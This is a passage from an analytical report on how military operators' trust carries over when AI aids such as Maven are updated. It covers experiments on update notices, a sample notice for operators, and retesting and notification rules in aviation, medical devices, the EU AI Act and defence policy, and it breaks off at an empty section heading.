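The closest thing to a user study that officials have described is a test that began in early March. About 25 "power users" from five military theatre commands, who already relied heavily on the department's AI tools, tried models from OpenAI, Google and others. The Pentagon wanted to know which models they favoured and which best supported operations. A senior official told Bloomberg that the models responded differently to the same prompts, and that adapting the prompt to each model helped to improve its results. Some users had expected to prefer Claude, but they resisted the alternatives less than the Pentagon had feared. The official declined to share any measurements.

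Usefully, the same people used several models in the test, as in the Civil War Photo Sleuth diary study. Both studies show what people think when they know they are comparing models, but not whether someone who gets a new model after months with another keeps accepting answers that she should now check. The Pentagon also ran its test on a platform separate from Maven, so users did not have Maven's screens and workflows to encourage their old habits. Power users learn a model's faults faster than most people, so their experience may be a poor guide to that of an ordinary analyst.

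Michael's reports that users like ChatGPT better are no substitute for such a study. Wang and Yin found that stated trust can change while reliance hardly does. Users may like a model because it writes clearly or answers quickly, and those qualities might even discourage them from checking its output.

Hegseth's January strategy requires the Chief Digital and AI Office to record how quickly programmes deploy AI, how much people use each system and how it affects missions. The department will base future funding decisions mainly on usage and mission effects. Usage is easy to count, but a heavy user may be relying on the aid well or badly. In the 1,000-contact example, the operator who accepted all of version 2's labels would use the aid more than one who checked the clear-view contacts, but would get fewer contacts right.

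Orders can also raise usage without any change in trust. One official told Vincent that team members may not bring in a product unless they have run it through AI at least once, partly so that they learn the skill. That team's usage would stay high even after a bad update. The department would learn more by recording how often users change or reject an answer, and whether they were right to do so, for each version and kind of task.

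### Why a before-and-after study is hard

To measure trust carryover in a real unit, a researcher would need to follow the same people across a version change. The earlier studies of military crews did not do this. Even the Army's work on Patriot's later software did not put the same crews through the same test on both versions.

Personnel turnover is the first obstacle. If operators serve nine-month tours with staggered starting dates, and a study must observe each person for three months before an update and three months after it, only the one in three who are between their third and sixth month on the day of the update would qualify. If a whole unit arrives and leaves together, the study could lose everyone or no one, depending on the date of the update. Replacements would bring rules from their own training, which may refer to a different version of the aid.

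Versions also overlap. In 2026, some Pentagon staff still used Claude while others had moved to a replacement or returned to manual work, and exemptions could let this continue after any deadline. Comparing versions is even harder where users choose their own model, because they presumably pick each one for tasks where they expect it to do well. A model might then appear more accurate merely because users give it easier work. A researcher would need a log of the version and prompt behind each answer. With updates every month or two, there may also be no six-month period in which only one thing changed.

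The Marine Corps may have unintentionally created a better opportunity to study whether trust carries over from one model to the next. About 5,500 Marines had used Maven by the summer, and from 1 October the Corps opened it to authorised personnel at every level. If the Pentagon's account of the dates is right, most of the newcomers have never worked with Claude in Maven. Researchers could compare them with the earlier users on tasks that Claude's replacement handles worse. If trust carries over, the earlier users should accept more wrong answers on those tasks, despite their greater experience. Because the earlier users came from selected units, the groups would also differ in other ways, and researchers would have to allow for this by also comparing them on tasks where the two models perform alike.

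The largest obstacle is finding out which of the aid's answers were right. After a strike, someone may examine the site, but usually nobody follows up on a vehicle that the aid left off its list. The confirmed cases would therefore include many of the aid's false alarms and few of its misses. A summary of intelligence reports is harder to score than a vehicle label, because an assessor has to read the original reports to find what the model left out. Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day, according to US officials. Checking one page in 10,000 would mean reading 600 pages a day, which would take 20 hours at two minutes a page.

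Training exercises avoid part of this problem because the organisers know where every vehicle is. They could run a recorded exercise through the old and new versions of an aid and show the results to the same operators a few weeks apart, before and after an update. The operators would face realistic screens and time pressure but not real danger, and they might check more carefully than usual if they knew someone was watching for mistakes.

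## Telling people what changed

A developer who has run two versions on the same labelled cases already knows how their performance differs, which an operator might need thousands of contacts to learn. If the developer told her in a form she could use, she could change her rule for relying on the aid on the day of the update. Researchers have tested only a few ways of passing on this information, and only with students and online volunteers, not military operators. The wording matters a good deal, because people who learn only that there is a new version tend to trust it more.

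### The advice to notify users

Microsoft's *Guideline 18*, one of its 18 guidelines for designing AI products, advises developers to tell users when an AI system adds or updates its capabilities, because users may need to form new expectations of what the system can do and how well. Microsoft's example is a fitness tracker that at first worked poorly going up hills or stairs. An owner who learns that it has improved can start to rely on it there.

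The example is an easy one, because an owner who misses the message just keeps ignoring a figure that is now good. Microsoft also warns that an update can make a system worse in some areas while improving it overall, but it gives no example of how to tell users what got worse. It tells developers to look for new errors with tools such as its Backward Compatibility library, which builds on the work of Bansal and colleagues.

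Saleema Amershi and colleagues drew up the guidelines in 2019 from more than 20 years of research. Their paper, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, also warns that inconsistent behaviour after updates can confuse users, erode their confidence and lead them to abandon a product. That concern is about keeping users, but a military operator often can't stop using an aid and may already be too confident in it.

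Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, studied responses to each guideline by showing about 1,300 online participants short descriptions of fictional office software that either followed a guideline or broke it. Participants said which they preferred and how they felt about each. Two of the 18 surveys failed because participants did not notice the difference. The researchers avoided high-stakes products such as self-driving cars, which they thought experts should evaluate. Surveys like these can show whether people want a notice, but not whether the notice leads them to check the right cases.

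Developers often tell users very little about updates. Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Model ChangeLists*, found that Microsoft's note on a February 2022 update to its image-recognition service mentioned only "general performance and AI quality improvements". OpenAI's post on the difference between two versions of GPT-3 gave two examples of their outputs. Mohanty and colleagues suggest that developers announce updates briefly or not at all because thorough testing for every specialised use can be impractical or too expensive.

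### What a bare announcement does to trust

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, tested whether a message could repair trust in an AI after a run of mistakes. Half of their 300 online participants classified shapes and the other half classified animals. Some items were familiar, such as circles and cats. Others were invented shapes or obscure animals, so participants could only guess or follow the AI.

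The simulated AI was right on eight of the first ten items, two of the next ten and eight of the last ten. Participants received no feedback. Before the last ten, one group saw no message. Each of the other groups saw an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better or a statement that the model had been updated, with a six-second wait to make the update believable. Each group had 30 people per task. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each set of ten.

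| Stated trust | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| After the first ten items (AI 80% right) | 3.94 | 4.42 |
| After the next ten (AI 20% right) | 3.20 | 3.72 |
| Fall | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Final advantage of the update message over no message | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The update message therefore raised trust by about as much as trust had fallen when the AI started making four times as many errors. People who saw the message ended up trusting the AI more than they had at the start, although it was no more accurate than it had been then. An apology also helped, a promise did about as well as no message, and a denial did worst.

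Some of this trust was warranted, because the AI did improve after the message. Its accuracy returned to the starting level, but the group that saw no message recovered only part of its trust. The message brought people closer to the right level of trust, but it also raised their trust above the level that the same accuracy had earned earlier. It did not indicate which items the AI would now get right.

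The experiment can't show whether the message would have raised trust in a bad update, because the AI improved in every group. One participant trusted the AI "almost completely again" after hearing about technical improvements, while another was encouraged partly because the AI also seemed to perform better. A direct test would show two groups the same message but improve the AI for only one. If trust rose nearly as much in the group whose AI hadn't improved, the message would be raising trust whether or not the aid had become more reliable.

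Pareek and colleagues think the message worked partly because it let participants blame the earlier mistakes on a faulty model that had now been replaced, and stop suspecting that the AI was misleading them. An operator could draw the same conclusion from a routine notice, but retraining doesn't replace a faulty model with a sound one. In the 1,000-contact example, version 2 corrects many of version 1's errors but also makes new ones.

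Participants also used items they knew to judge the AI on items they didn't. The odds that they accepted its label for an unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times as high if it had just labelled a familiar one correctly. Pareek and colleagues warn that this habit misleads people when the AI's accuracy differs between the two kinds of item, as it does in the 1,000-contact example. An operator who catches version 2 mislabelling a vehicle in clear view may trust it less in haze, where it has become more accurate than her own checks. A notice should therefore cover clear view and haze separately.

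A model's description can influence people even if they never see the model improve. Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, gave 42 students a practice job interview and later showed them ratings of how concise and anxious their answers had been. The ratings came from trained people, but the students believed an AI had produced them. Half the students read that a graduate student had built a basic model from 150 interview transcripts. The other half read that it was an advanced model from Meta, trained on 63 million news articles.

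Students who read about the advanced model gave themselves ratings closer to the system's. They were more likely to move an earlier rating towards the system's and more willing to apply its advice. Their stated trust was not reliably higher, although with 21 people in each group the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Everyone had to pass a short quiz on the description first, so the effect may be weaker where people only skim what they are told. Still, an announcement that calls the new version "more advanced" could make operators defer to it without giving them any reason to.

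These results also make it harder to judge a notice by surveying the people who read it. In Chu and colleagues' study, behaviour changed without a clear change in stated trust, whereas Wang and Yin found that changed explanations affected stated trust but not reliance. Pareek and colleagues used questionnaires to compare their messages, so their result may not carry over fully to what people accept. To find out whether a notice had worked, a unit would have to look at which labels its operators checked.

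An accuracy figure in a notice could mislead operators, even though it looks more neutral. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes large randomised experiments on how a model's stated and observed accuracy affect laypeople's trust. According to Pareek and colleagues, observed accuracy affected trust whatever the stated figure. But an operator observes little of the aid's accuracy in clear view, because she doesn't check its labels there. She may have only the stated figure to go on, and an overall rise from 90% to 94% would encourage her to keep accepting the labels that have become worse.

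### Showing the two versions side by side

Another approach is to show people both versions at work so they can see the difference. *Assessing Policy Updates* tested this with 280 online participants and a simulated agent that moved around a board. The agent gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for each step. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the software replaced the agent with whichever of several pre-trained agents best matched the corrections.

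One group received only a text notice, and the software installed every update for them, though the new agent was not always better. Over 18 test boards, it beat the old one in 65% of their comparisons. The other three groups watched the old and new agents play side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board where participants had just made their corrections, one on a random board, and one on the board where the agents' scores differed most.

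The choice of board mattered most when the update had done harm. People who saw the most-different board chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the same board again. The test statistics imply counts of 56 out of 77 choices and 29 out of 69. With so few choices, 42% is not statistically distinguishable from guessing, but the gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

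The familiar board was a poor guide because an agent can improve where people corrected it and get worse elsewhere. Participants who saw that board judged what happened on it better. When the update had helped there, they chose correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the most-different board. An operator who tests a new version on last week's pictures could misjudge it in the same way, especially if the developer retrained the aid on those pictures.

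Participants did not seem to know which demonstration had helped them more. Average satisfaction was 4.98 with the same board and 4.90 with the most-different one. They also rated the same board higher, 5.06 against 4.55, for helping them see what their corrections had changed. A unit that chose update briefings by asking operators which were most helpful might well pick the wrong kind.

People who saw the most-different board also finished with better agents, which scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 for people who saw a random board and 8.11 for those who got only the text notice. The text-notice group's agents scored lower partly because that group could not reject a bad update. At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent should play for a bonus. Those who saw the most-different board chose the agent most often, but the evidence of a difference is weaker here, and only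 the gap with the random-board group was clear.

Participants in the experiment decided whether to keep the new agent, while an operator usually gets the new version regardless and has to decide when to rely on it. Before each comparison, the researchers told participants that an update could make the agent worse. Even so, when an update had made the agent worse, those who saw the familiar board did no better than guessing. A general warning that "performance may vary" would probably not protect an operator either.

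The rule for choosing the board would also need to change. In the 1,000-contact example, accuracy rises by 28 percentage points in haze and falls by six in clear view. A developer who picked the pictures on which the two versions differ most would show hazy ones, and the operator would see the new version succeed where the old one had failed. She would think well of the update but learn nothing about the clear-view errors, which are the ones that will hurt her.

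A better rule would be to show operators cases that they used to accept without checking and that the new version gets wrong. In the example, these are the 43 clear-view contacts that version 1 labelled correctly and version 2 mislabels. Shown alone, these mistakes would make the aid look hopeless, so the developer would have to add that it labels 650 of 700 clear-view contacts correctly. Nobody has tested this rule. Like the most-different board, it requires a set of cases for which the developer knows the right answers.

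### Explanations that contrast the versions

A side-by-side demonstration shows operators that two versions differ, and an explanation might tell them why. Hatherley suggests developing software that answers what philosophers call bi-factual questions, which ask why one thing happened in one case and something else in a similar case. For example, an operator could ask why the current version labels a vehicle under netting "launcher" when the previous version labelled a similar vehicle "lorry". A heat map of only one version can't explain that difference.

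Hatherley has two objections to his own suggestion. First, such software would only approximate what the models do, so it might offer a plausible story about the change instead of the real reason, and users might then become overconfident. He cites a study in which ordinary explanation methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. Second, contrasting explanations give people more to think about and could overload them.

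Both objections are strong for an operator with a few seconds per contact, and the first is especially strong after an update. If she reads in the software that version 2 "now takes the rear deck into account", this will sound like progress whether or not the deck is a good sign of a launcher. Even a true explanation covers only one vehicle, and she needs to know how often the new version is wrong about vehicles of that kind.

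A simpler idea is to show operators where the two versions disagree without giving reasons. For some weeks after an update, the aid could run both versions and mark each contact they label differently. In the 1,000-contact example, the versions would disagree on 43 to 57 clear-view contacts, depending on how many of version 1's seven clear-view errors version 2 repeats. This range ignores any contacts that both versions label wrongly in different ways. If the operator checked only the contacts where the versions disagreed and accepted everything else, she would get between 981 and 987 contacts right. With version 1, she got 978 right and had to check 300.

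These numbers are invented, and the result is probably too favourable. Contacts that the two models disagree on are likely to be harder than average, so her checks would be right less than 95% of the time. Running two models takes more computing power, which a small drone may not have. If the old version is badly out of date, it will also disagree with the new one for no useful reason. But the method needs no labelled pictures, and unlike a written notice, it doesn't require her to remember anything.

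Hatherley concludes that, until someone finds a better remedy, the best choice for high-stakes work may often be a model simple enough for its users to follow. He argues that losing some accuracy could be worthwhile if people work better with the model. A simple model could suit an aid that ranks reports by a few known features. The approach is harder to apply to recognising vehicles in video, where a model has to work from raw pixels and even a short set of rules about them would mean nothing to an operator.

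### Running reports and automated summaries

Many developers publish a model card, a short document that gives a model's intended uses and its test results under various conditions. Hatherley notes that developers often neglect to revise it after updates. He proposes dynamic model reporting, in which the developer issues an "update card" with every new version. The card would list new performance figures, shifts in the make-up of the training data, and changes in limitations, error boundaries and biases. It could also describe a change in the model's general tendencies, such as calling a doubtful vehicle a launcher more readily than before.

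He doubts that this would be enough, for three reasons:

1. A developer who updates a model every other day could not keep the cards up to date.
2. The cards would describe the model's general characteristics and not how its reasoning had changed, so they would leave update opacity in place.
3. The extra reading could overload users.

The first objection matters less for aids that change every month or two, though it would rule out cards for continuous updating. The second depends on what operators need. By the standard Ferrario and Hatherley later set, a user has understood enough if she can name the basis of a difference and act on it. A line such as "worse in clear view, better in haze" would come close to meeting that standard, but an operator still couldn't tell from it whether to believe the label in front of her.

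The third objection is the most serious in a military setting. Most of what Hatherley lists would help the people who decide whether to install an update but would be useless to an operator on shift. The operator would need a separate notice that leaves out nearly all of it.

Someone also has to find out what belongs on the card. A developer can compare two versions in clear view and haze because someone thought to record the visibility. Errors may have moved along lines that nobody recorded, such as the colour of the vehicle. Eyuboglu and colleagues built partly automated summaries of changes between versions, which they call ChangeLists. Their method has three steps:

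1. Software groups test cases by similarity and looks for groups, or "slices", on which the two versions perform differently.
2. A person gives each slice a name, such as "black-and-white photographs". The software then picks a few examples for the person to label, which shows how well the name fits the slice, and adjusts the slice accordingly.
3. The developer publishes the slices in a web page that users can search by text or picture.

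The second step guards against misleading notices. If the slice of data on which the model got worse is mostly white vehicles but also includes vehicles photographed in strong sun, a notice about white vehicles would send operators to check the wrong things.

They applied the method to updates of six commercial services, three that tag images and three language models that answer questions. They found more than 100 slices on which performance changed significantly, including 63 on which it got worse. Between 2020 and 2022, for example, Google's image service became 17.7 percentage points less accurate at tagging people in black-and-white pictures, although its overall accuracy rose slightly. An army that used such a model on thermal images, which are usually in shades of grey, would want to know about such a loss.

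The same work includes a single figure that could warn a developer to look for such slices. It measures how unevenly an update changes results from case to case. For labels that are either right or wrong, the formula is:

*σ² = share of cases that changed between right and wrong − μ²*

Here *μ* is the change in accuracy. Assuming as few changes as the totals allow, version 2 in the 1,000-contact example gains 4 points of accuracy while 126 contacts change between right and wrong, so *σ* is about 0.35. The alternative version 2, which got 698 clear and 242 hazy contacts right, also reaches 94%, but only 40 contacts change, so *σ* is about 0.20. Calculating *σ* for both would give a developer some indication that the first needs a closer look. It doesn't show where the changes are or whether operators check those cases.

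ChangeLists still need work before they can serve as a remedy, despite their many slices. Software that searches many groups will find some that got worse by chance, so a developer should confirm a suspected weakness on new pictures before putting it in a notice. Eyuboglu and colleagues also needed known answers to judge performance, and these are scarce for recent military imagery. They asked engineers, product managers, researchers and open-source developers to think aloud about the reports, and the participants stressed the need for open evaluation of updates. Such interviews can show what professionals want from a report, but they don't measure whether anyone relies on the model more sensibly afterwards.

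The participants were also people who build products on top of these models and, unlike an operator, have time to search a list of slices. A ChangeList would benefit the operator by helping the developer replace "check in clear view" with something narrower.

### A sample update notice

The following notice is for the operator in the 1,000-contact example, and it adds a date, untested conditions and a sampling rule to that example.

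> From 06:00 on 14 March, your aid runs version 2. The screen looks the same, but the aid now makes its mistakes in different conditions. **Start checking labels in clear view.** About 7 in 100 are now wrong, up from 1 in 100. If you can't check them all, begin with those that someone will act on. **You can stop checking most labels in haze.** About 3 in 100 are now wrong, down from 31 in 100. Still check one in 20, so we can find out if this changes. We have not tested version 2 in snow or at night, so check every label there. The next screen shows vehicles in clear view that version 1 labelled correctly and version 2 does not. Any feedback on contacts from before 14 March is about version 1.

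The evidence for announcing the date and version of an update is fairly good. Participants in Mohanty and colleagues' experiment detected silent changes no better than chance, and an operator who doesn't know the date can't tell which version late feedback refers to. The notice leaves out the overall rise to 94% and the word "improved" because Pareek and colleagues and Chu and colleagues found that encouraging descriptions raise trust or agreement by themselves. Neither team tested whether a notice without such encouragement leads people to rely on an aid more appropriately.

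The instruction to start checking in clear view is based on the developer's comparison, in which version 2 got 50 of 700 contacts wrong. If those contacts resemble the ones in the field, the true error rate is probably between 5% and 9%, well above version 1's. No experiment has tested whether operators would follow the instruction, or for how long. Following it also takes nearly six hours of checks per 1,000 contacts, to get only about 20 more right than under her old rule. If a ChangeList had shown that the errors were on white vehicles, operators could have been asked to make 100 checks instead of 700.

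Less data supports letting her stop checking in haze, where version 2 made ten errors in 300 contacts. Its true error rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 6%, and her own checks are wrong 5% of the time. Even at 6%, she would get only about three more labels wrong per 300 than if she checked them all, and she would save more than two hours. The greater risk is that the haze or the enemy changes after she stops checking. Checking one hazy contact in 20 would give some warning of that, but slowly, because it is about 15 checks per 1,000 contacts.

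She may also ignore the permission. In Rittenberg and colleagues' experiment, people who began with a poor aid still distrusted it after it had become perfect. A notice might help, since the message in Pareek and colleagues' study restored stated trust after a bad spell, but their participants had seen only ten bad items, not months of them. Version 2 is also good enough in haze that her occasional checks would mostly confirm the notice, which may persuade her more than the figures do.

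The pictures on the next screen have the most direct experimental support, from *Assessing Policy Updates*, but that study used a different selection rule and a different decision. The pictures may also mislead her. If most of the vehicles shown happen to be parked beside buildings, she may decide to check only vehicles parked there. The developer could reduce this risk by choosing the pictures at random from the 43 errors and testing the notice on a few operators before sending it to everyone.

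## Rules on retesting, retraining and notice after a change

An operator gets notice of an update only if someone has compared the two versions, worked out what she should do differently and had a duty to tell her. Civil regulators have written detailed rules on these steps for aircraft and medical devices, and armed forces have written less detailed ones for weapons. The rules differ most in what must be retested after a change. Most require retesting only the machine, while aviation rules also require testing the people who use it.

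### Levels of differences training in aviation

When a manufacturer changes an aircraft, a board at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, works out how much training pilots of the older version need. The FAA's current guidance, *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), grades both the training and the check afterward on a scale from A to E.

| Level | Kind of difference | Minimum training | Check after training |
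|---|---|---|---|
| A | Minor, or obvious to the pilot | Self-study, such as a bulletin or handout | None at the time |
| B | A system or procedure that a lesson can explain | Lecture, video or computer course | Check on that task or system |
| C | Part of a task, which needs practice | Practice on a trainer for that system | Check on a similar device |
| D | Whole tasks that combine several skills | Device that simulates flight in real time | Partial proficiency check |
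| E | Large enough to need a high-fidelity setting | Full flight simulator or the aircraft | Full proficiency check |

A Level E difference can also mean that pilots need a separate type rating, a licence endorsement for a particular type of aircraft.

The manufacturer proposes a level, and the board tests the proposal on pilots:

1. For Level A or B, pilots fly a check in the old aircraft, so that examiners know how they normally perform. They then fly a check in the changed aircraft that covers the differences.
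2. If the manufacturer expects a larger difference, pilots fly the same manoeuvres in both aircraft, with no training on the changed one. If they fail, the board assigns Level E.
3. If they pass, pilots take the proposed training and a check, then fly realistic routes with ordinary weather and air traffic control. Examiners look for mistakes that the differences might cause.

The board therefore tests the operator and the machine together, using people with habits from the old version. An army could test an updated target-recognition aid in much the same way. The board doesn't test every change this way, and it can assess a minor avionics upgrade, for example, by analysis alone.

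The conditions for Level A make a good standard for update notices. Self-study is enough if a pilot could forget the information or never read it without harm, or if the difference is obvious and easy to adapt to. The shift of errors in the 1,000-contact example meets neither condition. The operator can't see it, and if she forgot the notice, the team would get 20 fewer contacts right per 1,000 than if she followed it. By aviation's standard, she would need at least a lesson and a check.

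The board can test only the differences it knows about, and it learns about most of them from the manufacturer. Differences training for 737 MAX pilots did not cover MCAS. Congress has since required the board to include airline pilots of varying experience from US and foreign carriers, according to Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*. The test pilots are now more like the pilots who will fly the aircraft, but that is little help with a difference nobody has listed. Differences between two trained models are harder to list than differences between two aircraft, because the developer can find them only by testing.

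### Change plans for medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, lets manufacturers seek approval for changes to an AI model before making them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again each time. The FDA first published its final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued a new edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

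A plan has three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes. As Healthcare Dive reported, it should also state whether the manufacturer will make them automatically or by hand, and whether every device will change in the same way or each site will get its own version.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and install each change, with pass marks fixed in advance.
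3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

A similar plan for a target-recognition aid might allow retraining on each season's imagery, as long as accuracy in clear view fell by no more than one percentage point. That limit would have stopped version 2 in the 1,000-contact example, because its accuracy in clear view fell by six points.

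Users learn about changes mainly through the device's labelling, which includes its instructions. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the labelling should state that the device has an authorised plan and describe the changes made under it. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) adds that the labelling should summarise each change and the inputs and outputs affected, and explain how users will be told about it. The plan's update procedures should also cover monitoring and the criteria for going back to an earlier version. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), which discusses the first edition, notes that the plan also needs to address end-user training.

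These are recommendations, since FDA guidance does not create legal duties. But the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains that, under a 2022 law, the agency can require a plan to include labelling for safe use as the device changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended. A manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may also need to apply again.

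The tests in a change plan mainly cover the device. A doctor who has used the old version for a year does not have to show that she can use the new one. A labelling change resembles Level A self-study, and the label may reach the hospital's purchasing staff but not her. The pass marks are probably the most useful part of the FDA's approach for a military aid, because a developer has to commit to them before it knows the results.

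### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI, requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. This is a check, which the provider can often carry out itself, that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider fixed and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

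In Ferrario and Hatherley's medical examples, a system's purpose changes when it is used on a new group of patients or starts making decisions it used to recommend. An unplanned update can also trigger a new assessment if it materially changes accuracy or the way people oversee the system. Many other changes do not trigger one, although they can still affect when users should rely on the system. In the 1,000-contact example, a retrained aid whose accuracy rose from 90% to 94% would probably stay within what the provider had planned.

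A new assessment covers the system and its documents, including the arrangements for human oversight, but not whether people who used the old version can work with the new one. The instructions for use must describe any changes the provider decided on in advance, but a description written before retraining can't show users where the new errors are.

These rules do not bind armed forces, because Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The same software could fall under the Act if a civilian emergency service used it. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest that organisations outside the Act's scope could adopt its method voluntarily.

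### Military rules

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on weapons with autonomous functions. It requires the department to verify and test changes made after a system has passed its initial operational test. Testers run a regression test on the software to confirm that the change has not weakened critical safety features and to find any new operating states, which are modes such as searching, tracking or waiting for permission to fire. They test any new states further as appropriate, and a larger change may lead to a new operational test of the whole system.

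Regression tests of this kind may miss a shift in errors. Version 2 of the target-recognition aid has the same modes and safety features as version 1 and switches between modes in the same way. Testers might treat its new labels as a new operating state or decide that nothing relevant had changed. A requirement to report negative flips by kind of case would remove this uncertainty.

The directive also requires the armed services to train operators, and to review that training periodically, so that operators understand what a system can and can't do in realistic conditions. A periodic review could easily fall months after an update. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so an aid on a drone that only films may fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that treating the chain of software behind a strike as a weapon system in its own right would need a new definition.

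The January 2023 text may be replaced. The Congressional Research Service (2026) listed it as the latest version in March. The presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS. The update was still pending on 24 July (Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*). The deadline passed on 3 September, and no replacement appears to have become public, so the 2023 text is still the one to follow.

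US law defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine how well a system works for typical military users, so it tests operators together with the machine. The Pentagon's Manual 5000.101, from December 2024, covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems. But a full field test takes time to organise, and a new version every month or two would leave little room for one. Kane and Chaudhry argue that generative models make testing once and deploying for good obsolete. They also say NSPM-11 made assurance, meaning evidence that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars but assigned no office or funding to it. The testing rules in Directive 3000.09 are department policy, not statute, so the board that Hegseth set up to remove "blockers" could presumably waive some of them.

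Another US rule, an instruction that took effect on 8 September, covers software development but not operators' habits. It requires people to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and software teams to record the models and versions they use to generate or test code (MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*).

Britain's JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, is broader. It covers AI across defence, including aids that are not part of a weapon, throughout a system's life. It relies mainly on general duties and named responsible officers, so project teams judge how much to retest after a particular change and whether operators should take part.

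| Rules | What someone retests after a change | How users learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| FAA differences training | Pilots with the aircraft, except for minor changes | Training at the assigned level, usually with a check |
| FDA change plans | The device | Labelling, and training if the plan includes it |
| EU AI Act | The system, if the modification is substantial | Instructions for use |
| US Directive 3000.09 | The weapon's software, and operators only if a new operational test follows | Training that the services review periodically |
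| UK JSP 936 | Depends on the project | Depends on the project |

### A threshold for notices

Operators who got a message about every change would soon stop reading them, and operators who got none would keep using old rules. Ferrario and Hatherley propose a middle course, in which a notice goes out only when a change is large enough to matter to users. Their scheme has four steps:

1. Before release, the provider chooses the dimensions to measure, such as accuracy, robustness or the effectiveness of human oversight, and a way to measure each. The results at time *t* form a list of numbers, *m(t)*.
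2. The provider divides the possible results into a few levels. In a simple example, accuracy is the only dimension and the boundaries are at 0.68 and 0.9.
3. If an update moves the system to another level, the provider escalates, for instance by correcting the system, withdrawing the update or repeating the assessment.
4. If the level stays the same, the provider calculates the distance *Δ* between the results at first deployment, *m(t₀)*, and the results after the update, *m(tᵢ)*. Users get a notice if *Δ* exceeds a threshold, *ε*.

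One simple distance adds up the changes in each dimension, treating gains and losses alike. The provider can also count losses more heavily than gains. These choices determine who gets a notice, as the 1,000-contact example shows. The table compares the harmful version 2 with the harmless alternative, which had the same overall accuracy but got 698 clear and 242 hazy contacts right.

| What the provider measures | Distance for the harmful version | Distance for the harmless version |
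|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Accuracy in clear view and in haze | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| The same, counting only losses | 0.06 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.05, a provider that measured overall accuracy would send no notice in either case. A provider that measured clear view and haze separately would send a notice in both cases, and one that counted only losses would send a notice only for the harmful version. But if providers counted only losses, operators would never hear that they could stop checking labels in haze.

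A more serious problem is that Ferrario and Hatherley always measure from first deployment. Suppose operators have received a notice about version 2 and now accept labels in haze. If version 3 behaves exactly like version 2, its distance from version 1 is still 0.34, so they get another notice with nothing new in it. If the developer then goes back to version 1, the distance is zero and nobody gets a notice, although 31% of the labels in haze are wrong again. Measuring from the last version operators were told about would fix both faults and also catch small changes that add up. Units that had skipped an update would need their own calculation, which software could do easily.

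A fixed baseline makes more sense for a regulator. When a manufacturer compares its device with another company's device that has changed under a plan, the FDA requires it to use the version cleared before those changes. Otherwise, a series of small changes could lead to devices very different from any the FDA had reviewed.

Ferrario and Hatherley prefer sharp steps between levels because a smooth scale might cause repeated reassessment after small fluctuations. But sharp steps can cause the same problem when an aid scores near a boundary. An aid that is right 90% of the time will usually score between about 88% and 92% on different sets of 1,000 test cases, so chance alone could move it from one level to another.

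Their main example is a system that advises emergency doctors on where to treat stroke patients. After eight months of use, the hospitals' scanners get new firmware, and the provider retrains the model on recent cases. Overall performance rises slightly, but the system now recommends a transfer more often for some elderly patients. The level has not changed, but the distance exceeds the threshold, so a banner on the doctors' screen gives the date of the update and warns that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before. Tapping it opens a summary of what changed and in which direction. Managers and auditors get fuller records.

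The banner is better than a general warning because it names a group of patients. But it has no instruction on what the doctor should do differently, and a doctor in a hurry may not tap it. An operator with ten seconds per contact may not tap it either, and would do better with the instruction on the first screen.

Ferrario and Hatherley also want users or their organisations to acknowledge each notice, so that investigators can later establish who knew what. In their example, a patient is harmed four days after an update because a junior doctor did not know about it. The provider can show that the system stayed within its limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that she knew about the change. If notices were recorded, a provider that judged an update too small to mention would have to answer for that judgement.

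Ferrario and Hatherley go too far when they treat decisions after an acknowledged notice as made "under conditions of appropriate reliance". Tapping to acknowledge a notice doesn't prove that the operator understood it. If investigators assumed it did, they could blame an operator for a decision she made without time to read the notice. Nobody has tested the scheme with users, and Ferrario and Hatherley leave the dimensions and thresholds for each field to later work.

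### The objection that delay costs lives

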